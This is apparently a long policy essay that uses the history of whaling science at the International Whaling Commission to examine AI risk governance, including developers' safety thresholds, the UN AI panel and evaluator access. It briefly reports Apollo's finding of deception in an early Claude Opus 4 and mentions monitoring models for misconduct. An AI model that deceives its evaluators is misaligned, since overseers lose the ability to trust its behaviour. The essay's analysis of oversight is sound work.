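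Hammond was right that the reasons were political. Once governments had accepted the formula, Norway and Japan would have had a stronger claim to a quota and less need to compromise on inspection. Norway was also defying the Commission with a plan to catch 296 minke whales that year, 160 of them commercially. A government that opposed whaling or distrusted whalers had an understandable reason to withhold its agreement until it had the whole package. It is not improper for elected governments to bargain this way.

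Even so, the scientists had good reason to complain. The Commission had justified the moratorium by uncertainty and had them spend eight years working on how to deal with it. When they were satisfied that they had done so, governments pointed to other obstacles. Gummer said openly that he had several conditions, but in the same debate he criticised Norway for rejecting the "scientifically based decisions" of an organisation to which it belonged. It is inconsistent to use science to hold Norway to the moratorium while refusing the scientists' unanimous advice on what should follow it.

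The Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 and kept the moratorium, as Hammond had said it could. Members never agreed on an inspection system, which has prevented commercial whaling from resuming under the Commission's rules. Their failure to agree does not show whether inspection was a genuine obstacle or a convenient one, because governments that opposed whaling had little reason to solve the problem.

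In 1993 the Commission rejected a recommendation without refuting the finding behind it. Morishita and Goodman blamed the Commission's dysfunction on "deep philosophical and political divisions" and saw politics within the Scientific Committee as part of the problem. But if the divisions were philosophical, no scientific finding could have resolved them. Their criticism is most persuasive against governments that presented a moral objection to whaling as a gap in the data.

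### Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

AI evaluators face the same division between estimating a risk and accepting it. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth £1 billion, but criminals might use it to cause a disaster costing £50 billion. On average, release is worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster is below 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of £50 billion is £1 billion. But if the developer would keep all the benefit and pay only a tenth of the damage, its own break-even point is 20 per cent. If an evaluator puts the chance at 5 per cent, the same finding implies that the developer would gain from release and the public would lose.

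Real estimates are far less precise, and many people would reject even a small chance of mass deaths regardless of the average. The example still shows why it matters who chooses the limit. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. They agreed on an estimate, but whether the risk was low enough to accept was a separate question.

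At present, developers mostly answer that question themselves. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the companies set the thresholds and no outsider verifies them. The companies being evaluated also design most of the safety tests. The panel concluded that without rigorous independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

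The American government has so far declined to set a limit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Officials may learn during those 30 days that a model is dangerous, but the order does not set a level of danger at which the developer must stop.

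The defence that governments had in 1993 is much weaker when a company uses it. Gummer could say that governments, not scientists, should decide how to treat whales, and he had to defend his position in Parliament. A developer can likewise say that an evaluator has no authority to decide what risk society should run, but the developer has no such authority either, and it profits from the release.

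The distinction between findings and choices also helps in interpreting a developer's reply to an evaluator. When Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic replied partly that the test scenarios were artificial. That reply disputes the finding, and better tests could help resolve the dispute. If Anthropic had instead said that it accepted the chance of deception because the model was so useful, more testing would not have resolved the disagreement, and critics would have had to argue about the choice and whether Anthropic was entitled to make it.

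### A UN panel that may not recommend

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the nearest counterpart in AI to a scientific committee that reports to an assembly of states. The UN General Assembly founded it without a vote in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They review existing research outside the military field and produce an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They present the report at a new yearly forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and their co-chairs may also discuss the panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

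The panel is in some ways freer than the whaling scientists, because governments do not send their own representatives to it and it can write briefs on subjects it considers important. But unlike the Scientific Committee, which could recommend catch limits, the panel may not recommend anything, and its founding resolution gives it no right to developers' data.

The UN AI panel's independence from governments was controversial. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed it. On the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summaries written for policymakers. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested a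 similar role for governments on the AI panel, with a council of 40 states that could amend the report by a two-thirds vote. It also suggested a working group to propose possible thresholds for judging risk. The Assembly's resolution includes neither the council nor the working group.

An advantage of government approval is that states that have approved a finding line by line cannot easily claim later that they never accepted it. But they can also weaken the finding first, as the whaling scientists did with their own advice, and the process is slow. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, while the AI panel published its first report less than five months after its members' terms began.

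Avoiding recommendations did not protect the panel from opposition. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as quoted in WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel had no power to dictate anything and had not yet published a finding. The United States was objecting to the UN's involvement, so more careful science would not have answered the objection.

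In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that AI abilities were advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them, and that there was no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The uncertainty behind the 1982 moratorium was similar. The panel's mandate did not let it say whether governments should act early or wait.

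Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. But at the launch, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

They did not keep findings and political choices entirely apart. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were "too high". Calling them "too high" is a judgement about what people should tolerate, and goes beyond a finding about how high they are, which is itself very uncertain. The report itself contains mild advice, for instance that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary measures.

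Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definitions are political too. The panel describes AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio objects that this leaves out the people who build them, which could lead governments to overlook who is responsible. The criticism seems overstated, because the panel also says that private firms decide on safeguards and releases. But Salvaggio is right that a definition can be political even when its tone is neutral.

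Governments received the report politely. It went before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Participants in a later private discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the report had widened the UN's attention from capacity to include safety, and some of them found the Geneva talks abstract.

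If that account is right, the panel may have had some influence on what governments discuss. There is no sign yet that it has changed a decision, though five months is too soon to expect that. It will also be hard to tell whether governments are ignoring the panel, because they can only refuse a specific recommendation. If the panel never makes one, there will be no refusals on record even if governments do nothing.

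The panel has sound reasons to accept the bar on making recommendations. Its members have no mandate to decide how much risk the world should run, and governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same evidence. Recommendations would also give hostile governments an easy reason to dismiss the findings. The bar protects the panel's credibility to some extent, but it also hides any failure to act.

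A finding can expose that failure without a recommendation if it is specific enough to compare with a decision. Once the Committee of Three had estimated the sustainable catch of fin whales in 1963, anyone could see that the Commission's limit was too high. The AI panel could make similar conditional statements, such as that a government wanting to keep a certain risk below one in a thousand would need a particular test or safeguard.

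The 2026 report contains nothing so exact, and the panel may not know enough to provide it. The panel acknowledges, for example, that scientists poorly understand how much AI raises the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic. But it could still report that no existing test can show that a model's risk is below a stated level. Governments would then have to decide whether to allow such models anyway. The panel's mandate seems to allow findings of this kind, and its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

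## Rules agreed before the numbers are known

When governments vote on a catch limit after reading the scientists' estimate of the sustainable yield, they know how much each proposed limit would hurt their fleets, and they bargain accordingly. If they have already agreed to keep the catch below that yield, the estimate largely determines the limit. A government can still refuse to cut its catch, but only by openly breaking a rule it has accepted.

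The rule the Commission adopted in 1965 for the 1967/68 Antarctic catch was of this kind, and the limit that followed was near the bottom of the scientists' range. That rule covered only one season, but from 1974 the Commission tried to write lasting ones.

### The three classes of 1974

The Australian compromise of 1974 became known as the New Management Procedure. It sorted whale stocks (populations that whalers hunt as a unit) into three classes by comparing each stock's current size with the size that would give the largest sustainable yield. For baleen whales, scientists usually put this benchmark at 60 per cent of the original number.

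| Class | Size of the stock | Commercial catch allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial management stock | More than 20% above the benchmark | Generally up to 90% of the largest sustainable yield |
| Sustained management stock | Between 10% below and 20% above | Up to 90% of that yield, falling steeply once the stock is below the benchmark |
| Protection stock | More than 10% below | None |

The ban on hunting protection stocks was the best part of the procedure. Once a stock was classified this way, nobody had to negotiate how much to cut the catch. The rule ended commercial catching of Antarctic fin whales in 1976, ten years after the Scientific Committee had asked the Commission to consider a ban.

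For stocks near the benchmark, the rule required more precision than the scientists could supply. It cut the catch limit by a tenth of its full value for every 1 per cent that a stock was below the benchmark. Suppose a stock originally numbered 100,000, so that its benchmark is 60,000, and its largest sustainable yield is 1,000 whales a year. If 58,000 whales remain, the stock is about 3.3 per cent below the benchmark and the limit falls from 900 to 600. If only 53,000 remain, the stock is more than 10 per cent below and the limit is zero. Two scientists whose estimates differed by less than a tenth could therefore recommend different limits, one of 600 whales and the other of zero, and estimates of whale numbers were seldom that accurate. The scientists could also disagree about the original number and the yield.

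The procedure did not specify how to allow for such doubts. In one case it favoured the whalers when evidence was lacking, because it classed a stock that had held steady under constant catches as sustained unless positive evidence pointed to another class. A background note to the IWC's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists the resulting difficulty in agreeing catch limits among the reasons for the moratorium, along with differing attitudes to whaling.

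The New Management Procedure set in advance what governments would do about a depleted stock. But scientists still argued each year about whether the stock was depleted, and any government that disliked the agreed response had a reason to prolong the argument.

### A procedure designed for bad data

When the Scientific Committee began work on a replacement, it assumed that its data would stay poor. The Revised Management Procedure therefore uses only the history of catches and a series of estimates of whale numbers from surveys at sea, each with its margin of error. It does not use the whales' ages or how long boats take to find them, which scientists had argued over in the 1950s.

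The Commission gave the Committee three aims. Catch limits should be fairly stable from year to year, the risk of seriously depleting a stock should be acceptably low, and the long-term catch should be as high as possible. These aims conflict, because a higher catch brings more risk and a limit that responds quickly to bad news is less stable.

Several scientists proposed formulas, and the Committee tested them on imaginary whales. A test went roughly as follows:

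1. The programmers invented a population and fixed its true size, growth rate and history.
2. The computer produced catch records and surveys for that population, with errors in them.
3. The formula, working only from the flawed data, set a catch limit.
4. The computer removed that many whales, let the others breed, and repeated the process for 100 simulated years.
5. The scientists ran the test many times and compared how many whales survived, how many the whalers caught and how much the limit jumped about.

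The tests could include cases where whalers reported only half their catch and cases where surveys overestimated the number of whales by 50%. Hammond and Donovan (2024) describe the principle as taking scientific uncertainty explicitly into account. In 1991 the Committee chose a formula proposed by the scientist Justin Cooke.

Testing of this kind meant that the scientists had to agree on which errors the formula should withstand, and no longer on how many minke whales lived in an ocean. They could discuss those errors without knowing whose quota would shrink. Someone like Slijper, the Dutch dissenter of the 1950s, could have asked for a test in which the whales were not declining, and everyone could have examined the result.

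The simulations covered only a century, which is short for animals that breed slowly. The scientists chose that length partly because computers around 1990 could not manage longer runs. Later runs of 300 years showed that many simulated populations were still rising after the first hundred. The tests also covered only the errors that someone had thought to include.

### From a survey to a catch limit

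The formula at the centre of the procedure is short. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give it in the following form, with the usual values filled in:

limit = 3 × growth parameter × (depletion − 0.54) × population

"Depletion" here means the share of the original population that remains, so a higher figure means more whales are left. The growth parameter measures how quickly the population can replace its losses, and the procedure allows values from 0 to 0.05. If depletion is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. This threshold matches that of the old protection class, which was 10 per cent below a benchmark of 60 per cent.

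For example, a population of 50,000 whales might stand at 74 per cent of its original number and have a growth parameter of 0.02. Its depletion exceeds the line by 0.74 − 0.54, or 0.20, so the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 50,000, or 600 whales a year. In the population model that Huseby and Aldrin describe, this population would increase by about 642 whales a year without hunting, so it would still grow slightly with a catch of 600.

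A population that originally numbered 100,000, again with a growth parameter of 0.02, shows how the formula's limit changes as numbers rise.

| Whales remaining | Catch limit | Yearly growth without hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 1,064 |
| 60,000 | 216 | 1,089 |
| 70,000 | 672 | 1,013 |
| 80,000 | 1,248 | 817 |
| 100,000 | 2,760 | 0 |

Under the formula, catches take only about a fifth of the yearly growth of a population at 60 per cent of its original size, so the population recovers. A population that has never been hunted shrinks until about 75 per cent of it remains, at which point the catch equals the growth. Unlike the 1974 rule, the formula has no sudden drop in the catch limit at its protection line, because the limit is already close to zero just above it. A small error in the population estimate therefore changes the catch only a little.

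The examples treat growth, depletion and survey bias as known, which they are not. The real procedure tries many combinations of the three and calculates how well each fits the data. Each combination gives its own catch limit. The procedure sorts these limits from lowest to highest and, weighting them by probability, takes the one about 41 per cent of the way up.

Suppose, to simplify, that ten combinations are equally likely and give limits of 0, 0, 0, 100, 250, 400, 600, 800, 1,100 and 1,500 whales. Their average is 475, but the procedure uses the value 41 per cent of the way up the list, which is the fifth, so the limit is 250. If the fourth and fifth values were also zero, the limit would be zero, because the procedure allows no catch if the calculated chance that the population is below the 54 per cent line is at least 41 per cent.

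The procedure is also designed to respond slowly to good news. It gives the survey data only a sixteenth of their normal statistical weight, as if the margins of error were four times as wide, so one high count cannot raise the limit sharply. Imprecise data widen the range of possible limits and tend to lower the one chosen. A government that wants a larger catch therefore has a reason to pay for better surveys, whereas in the 1950s it could gain from continued uncertainty.

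Governments still had political choices to make, but they could make them before seeing the result. The Commission itself set the threshold at 54 per cent. It also agreed a "tuning" level of 72 per cent, roughly the share of the original population that should remain after a century of hunting in a standard test.

### Accepted in 1994 and never used

The Commission accepted a draft of the procedure in 1992, declined to adopt the finished version in 1993, and accepted it in 1994. By then the scientific case for the procedure was stronger than when Taylor complained that outsiders could hardly follow the method. *Whaling* (1994), a notice from the American ocean agency NOAA, announced the report of an independent scientific review of the algorithm. The Scientific Committee considered the concerns arising from the review and agreed that the Committee had dealt with them adequately.

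The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the Scientific Committee's specification of a procedure for calculating catch limits as completing the main scientific part of a future management system. It declared that nobody should change the specification without the Commission's express instruction. The commercial catch limit for every whale population would be zero unless the procedure produced a higher one.

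Under the same resolution, the Commission would not apply the scientists' formula until the whole Revised Management Scheme was in the Schedule. Besides the formula, the scheme had to include inspectors, observers and ways to keep the total catch within the limits. Even with the scheme in place, the Commission would have to approve each calculated limit, and the moratorium stayed in force.

Governments had good reasons to demand inspection. The resolution mentions the Soviet under-reporting, and the formula can withstand only so much false reporting. The talks that began in 1994 became stuck on practical questions, which the background note of 2002 lists: how many international observers should sail with the fleets, how the Commission should track the ships, how quickly whalers must report a kill, who would keep a register of the whales' DNA, and who would pay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's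 *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) records that the Commission recognised an impasse in 2007. The Commission has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit.

The Commission had agreed how to calculate a catch limit but not when to start using one. Adding the scheme to the Schedule required three-quarters of the votes, so a little over a quarter could block it. Governments that opposed whaling needed only to wait, since the catch limit in the meantime was zero. Whaling governments had a similar advantage in 1963, when a failed vote would have restored the old, higher Antarctic limit.

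Britain later sought stricter conditions. In *The International Whaling Commission*, a policy paper written after the 2008 meeting, the UK Government opposed any commercial catch limits until the Commission had a complete scheme to which no member objected. This was a sensible precaution, given what objections had done to the Antarctic limits. But it would also have let any single government keep the ban in place, and Britain stated in the same paper that it opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunts.

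The paper also challenged the scientific settlement, arguing that the 54 per cent line was too low by modern standards and that the formula treated killing as the only use of whales and left out others, such as whale-watching. Both are fair points about the procedure's purpose. But the paper still insisted that all countries adopt the agreed version, including the 54 per cent line, and criticised Norway for using lower tuning levels to raise the quotas it set for itself. After Japan left the Convention, its RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* likewise used a level of 60 per cent instead of 72. The formula remained a common method, though each side preferred different settings.

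Fisheries bodies have since adopted similar rules and put them into practice. ICCAT (2022), the commission for Atlantic tuna, adopted a procedure for setting bluefin catches after admitting that it had often struggled to set them from its scientists' advice. A draft rule for North Atlantic swordfish from ICCAT (2024) addresses the point that the whaling resolution avoided, by saying that the commission "shall adopt" the catch the procedure gives unless the scientists identify exceptional circumstances. Members would have no general right to reconsider a catch because they disliked it. But tuna-fishing governments agree that people may catch tuna, and no wording could have created an equivalent agreement about whales in the whaling commission.

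### Subsistence hunts and the bowhead dispute

The Commission generally follows its scientists' advice on hunting by Indigenous and other local communities for their own food. These hunts take place in Alaska, the Russian Far East, Greenland and the Caribbean island of Bequia. The moratorium does not cover them, and most governments accept them in principle. The Scientific Committee therefore has the narrower task of judging whether a given number of kills would harm the stock.

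The present arrangement grew out of a bitter dispute. The 1974 procedure forbade only commercial hunting of depleted stocks, so Alaska's Iñupiat and Yupik whalers could continue to hunt bowheads, which commercial fleets had nearly wiped out in the nineteenth century. The hunt was growing, and in 1977 the Scientific Committee believed that perhaps one or two thousand bowheads were left, so it advised a catch of zero. That June the Commission agreed and removed the hunters' exemption.

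The hunters answered that the scientists had missed whales passing far offshore and beneath the ice. The United States had led the campaign against commercial whaling but was now asking for an exception for its own citizens. Lodging an objection would have weakened its case against the whaling nations, so it asked the Commission to reconsider instead. The Scientific Committee repeated its advice, but in December the Commission allowed the Alaskans to land 12 bowheads or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first. The limit on strikes mattered because some wounded whales escape and die.

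In December 1977 the Commission refused the Scientific Committee's advice and accepted a risk to the whales, because it gave weight to the hunters' need for food and to their culture. The hunters turned out to be largely right about the count. Later surveys, which added underwater microphones to the lookouts on the ice, found several thousand bowheads, but the Commission could not have known that when it made its decision.

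Later rules made that choice explicit. According to the IWC's *Annual Report 1999* (1999), the limits must not seriously increase the risk of extinction, must let communities hunt indefinitely at a level suited to their needs, and must keep stocks at a productive size or bring them to one. The scientists then developed separate formulas, called Strike Limit Algorithms, for the hunts and tested them by simulation, as they had tested the commercial formula. Unlike that formula, these use the community's need as well as the state of the stock.

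Even here, the Commission did not always act on good advice. In 2012 it approved the other subsistence quotas it was considering but not Greenland's. Critics doubted that Greenlanders needed as many whales as they had asked for, and scientists could not resolve that doubt by assessing the stock. Two years later the Commission agreed to limits for Greenland.

In 2018 the Commission made renewal largely automatic. The IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule* provide that from 2026, once the scientists have developed the appropriate formula, the limits "shall be extended every six years" if three conditions hold: the Scientific Committee advises that the limits will not harm the stock, no country that relies on the hunt has asked for a change, and the Commission finds that the country has met the timetable and is continuing the same hunt. The limits for 2019 to 2025 allowed hunters to land up to 392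 bowhead whales from the stock off Alaska and Russia, an average of 56 a year, and to strike up to 67 a year, plus any unused strikes carried over from earlier periods.

The Commission first used the renewal procedure in September 2024. The Scientific Committee had advised that none of the current limits would harm the stocks, and the members extended them for six years by consensus. According to ECO Magazine's *Progress Made on Scientific Measures at the International Whaling Commission Meeting*, the limits did not change. Nick Gales, who chaired the meeting, said that the 2018 negotiations had been difficult and that the decision showed trust now existed.

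Renewal used to require a fresh vote, so a little over a quarter of the votes could end a lawful hunt. Now a hunt continues if the scientists find no harm and the other conditions hold. A community that wants more whales must still seek a new decision, so the rule mainly protects what everyone has already accepted. The one successful renewal involved no controversial finding. It would be a harder test of the arrangement if the Committee advised that an established hunt was harming its stock.

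### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks are also rules agreed in advance. An evaluator who finds that a model has crossed a threshold in one of these frameworks can hold the company to what it published, which is a stronger position than only reporting a worrying result.

In the whaling commission, governments voted for the rule, the scientists applied it, and changing it required another vote. An AI developer usually adopts, applies and changes its own rules. Anthropic, which calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", brought three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes each version with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow the revisions but have no say in them.

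The decision about whether the rule applies can be informal. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model already did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer settle the question. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. They knew the work well, but they were judging whether their own employer's precautions should become stricter.

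The threshold that Anthropic said it had met in November 2026 is more elaborate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can reach it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as would take two without significant help from AI. The second way also requires that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

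This threshold has the same weakness as the whaling classes of 1974, because a small difference in an uncertain estimate can change the result. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97, but no one can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

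Anthropic's rule deals with this partly by applying when the company will "observe or expect" such a doubling. The company relied on expectation in its announcement of 10 November, a day after publishing its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, and the Revised Management Procedure can also stop a hunt before anyone is certain. But the procedure fixes how much doubt is enough, at about 41 per cent, whereas Anthropic decides for itself how strongly it must expect a doubling.

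Meeting the threshold had fewer automatic consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. On the day Anthropic declared it met, the company was still evaluating what that implied. The policy links the threshold to plans that include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for misconduct by staff and by models, and doing more ambitious security research and alignment tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by 6 October the company had already completed one related goal, due in January 2027, by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards. The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

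Larger steps came 20 days later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws that would include "speed limits" on AI systems building their own successors. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports. The company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

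It isn't clear that the threshold caused these substantial measures. Neither Lotz nor Nolan connects them with the threshold, and Amodei described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted. Anthropic was also under outside pressure. Nolan notes that protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, days after a coalition declared that it was not a safe AI lab. If the policy had required a six-week delay once the threshold was met, everyone could have seen whether the rule worked.

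A company that sets its own waiting period may choose a shorter one than it would have the law require. Amodei proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one, while Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. He can fairly reply that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and that 14 days is more than anyone else has promised. Whaling governments made much the same argument about cutting their catches alone.

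Developers can also remove a threshold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked how well its models could persuade people to change their beliefs. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards. The company rated several models "medium", one step below. In April 2025 it revised the framework and stopped tracking persuasion, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. An evaluator who later found a highly persuasive model could therefore no longer cite a rule that barred its release. There was a case for the change, since persuasion is hard to measure and harder to link to a catastrophe.

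The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company promised to first check that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause resembles the second waiting period in the whaling treaty, since both protect a careful party from losing out to a careless one. In the 1950s, the waiting period allowed a single Dutch objection to lead to seven others.

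## When the party under assessment controls the data

Even a rule that everyone accepted in advance needs reliable data. The Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from surveys and catch records, and the whalers supplied the catch records. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends on how fast the company is improving its models, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence of that speed. A party that holds the data can weaken an adviser by withholding or falsifying figures, even if it accepts all the advice.

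### The catch of each factory ship

In March 1958 the scientists advising the Commission noticed that the Antarctic fleets were catching far more sei whales than before. According to Holt, they could think of three explanations. The fleets might have been hunting further north, where sei whales are more common. Unusually warm water might have brought the whales further south. Or the gunners might have been shooting this smaller species because they could no longer find enough of the larger ones, which would have been a serious warning.

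Totals for the whole Antarctic could not show which explanation was right, but the catches of individual factory ships might have. If ships that stayed in their usual waters were also taking more sei whales, a move north could not be the whole explanation. If those ships were also finding fewer fin whales per day of hunting, scarcity would look likely. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which the Norwegian government maintained, had the figures for individual ships. The scientists said these figures might help settle the question, but they did not get the figures because the information was commercially sensitive.

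The companies had commercial reasons for secrecy. In the 1957/58 season the catch ranged from about 500 units for some factory ships to 1,600 for the Soviet one, and a company that learned where a rival had done well could send its own boats there. The five whaling governments were also about to negotiate national shares. But the Bureau could have let the scientists work on the data in confidence, since they did not need to publish the figures.

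Having the data would probably not have changed the catch limit that year. Most of the scientists already thought on other grounds that the fleets were killing too many whales, and the Commission still left the limit unchanged. But without the data, the scientists could not rule out two harmless explanations for the rise in sei whale catches, at a time when the Dutch delegates were insisting that the evidence could not support any recommendation.

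### False returns

The Soviet Union did more damage by submitting false figures than it would have by withholding data. Other countries' scientists would have known what data they were missing, but they used the false figures in good faith.

Several governments objected to the Antarctic limit of 14,500 units for 1956/57. The Soviet Union did not, and called the reduction "a correct and progressive step towards conservation of whale stocks". Holt remarks that this statement looks different given what people later learned about Soviet catch statistics.

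In the 1990s, the biologist Alexey Yablokov and other Russian scientists disclosed that Soviet fleets had killed about 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere between the late 1940s and the early 1970s but had reported only about 2,700. The fleets killed about 25,000 of those whales in two seasons, 1959/60 and 1960/61. Humpback catches at shore stations in Australia and New Zealand collapsed soon afterwards, and scientists had to explain the collapse using official catch figures that were much too small to account for it.

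How such false reports affect a population estimate depends on the method. In the 1960s, scientists used the extra time boats needed to find a whale to estimate the original population. With this method, halving the reported catch halves the estimate. Under-reporting therefore makes the population look smaller than it was, which could even lead scientists to recommend a lower catch than they otherwise would.

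Underreported catches are more dangerous when scientists have a direct count of the surviving whales. Suppose a survey finds 30,000 whales and the records show that fleets have killed 20,000. Leaving out births and natural deaths, the population started at 50,000 and 60 per cent remain. If the fleets really killed 70,000, it started at 100,000 and only 30 per cent remain. The Revised Management Procedure allows no hunting below 54 per cent of the original population, so the false records could turn a catch limit of zero into a small legal hunt. The scientists tested the procedure against whalers who reported only half their catch, but the Soviet humpback returns understated the catch by far more.

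Crews on some whaling ships, including Soviet ones, also falsified the lengths of whales. The Commission set minimum lengths for most species to protect young animals, so a crew that killed a short whale had a reason to record a greater length. Scientists use lengths to judge whether hunters are killing whales before they can mature and breed, so a false length hid both the crew's offence and a sign that the population was in trouble.

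### Observers of another nationality

The Commission's original rules required every factory ship to carry at least two inspectors, so that one could be on duty at any hour. But the government whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid them.

The weakness of this system was plain at the Commission's meeting in Moscow in July 1955. Japan alleged that the *Olympic Challenger*, a Greek-run factory ship flying Panama's flag, had hunted humpbacks outside the permitted days. Panama had reported no offences, and its commissioner replied that the inspectors were competent and trustworthy officers of his government. The Commission changed the layout of the form for reporting offences and took no other action.

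Norway proposed a better system, in which the Commission itself would appoint an observer to each factory ship from a country other than the ship's own. The observers would report directly to the Commission, and the whaling countries would cover the cost in proportion to the number of expeditions they sent. Holt dates the proposal to 11 May 1955 but also says that the Tokyo meeting of July 1954 overlooked it, so one of the dates must be wrong.

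The Moscow meeting quickly decided that it could do nothing effective about the proposal, which was probably out of order. The Convention did not allow the Commission to change the inspection rules in the Schedule, so governments would first have to amend the treaty. They signed a protocol to do so in November 1956, but every party had to ratify it. Seven had not done so by June 1957, including the Netherlands and the United States. A year later it still lacked ratification by Brazil, Mexico and Panama, none of which had an Antarctic fleet by then. The protocol came into force on 4 May 1959.

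The protocol only allowed the Commission to make rules about inspection. Governments argued over those rules for more than a decade, and international observers did not begin work on the factory ships until 1972. The two worst seasons of illegal Soviet humpback hunting began within months of the protocol taking effect.

Observers might not have stopped all of it, since two or three people can't watch every catcher boat over a large stretch of ocean. But a factory ship has to haul each whale on board to process it, and nobody on deck could have mistaken thousands of humpbacks for fin whales. The Soviet Union's long resistance to the scheme suggests it expected observers to make a difference.

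### The British institute's lost access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a new model that the company released in two forms at the start of September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards in those fields and was available only to approved people and organisations.

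Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without first giving it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before. The company said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to give foreign partners access as soon as possible. The Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. The institute still had access to at least one other American model, OpenAI's new Astra, which it tested in the same week.

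Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official said the aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

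The stated reason makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding security flaws gives its first users a head start they can use for defence. It justifies letting American agencies test first more than it justifies keeping an ally's testers away until after the release. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Once customers could use these models, withholding them from the institute protected much less.

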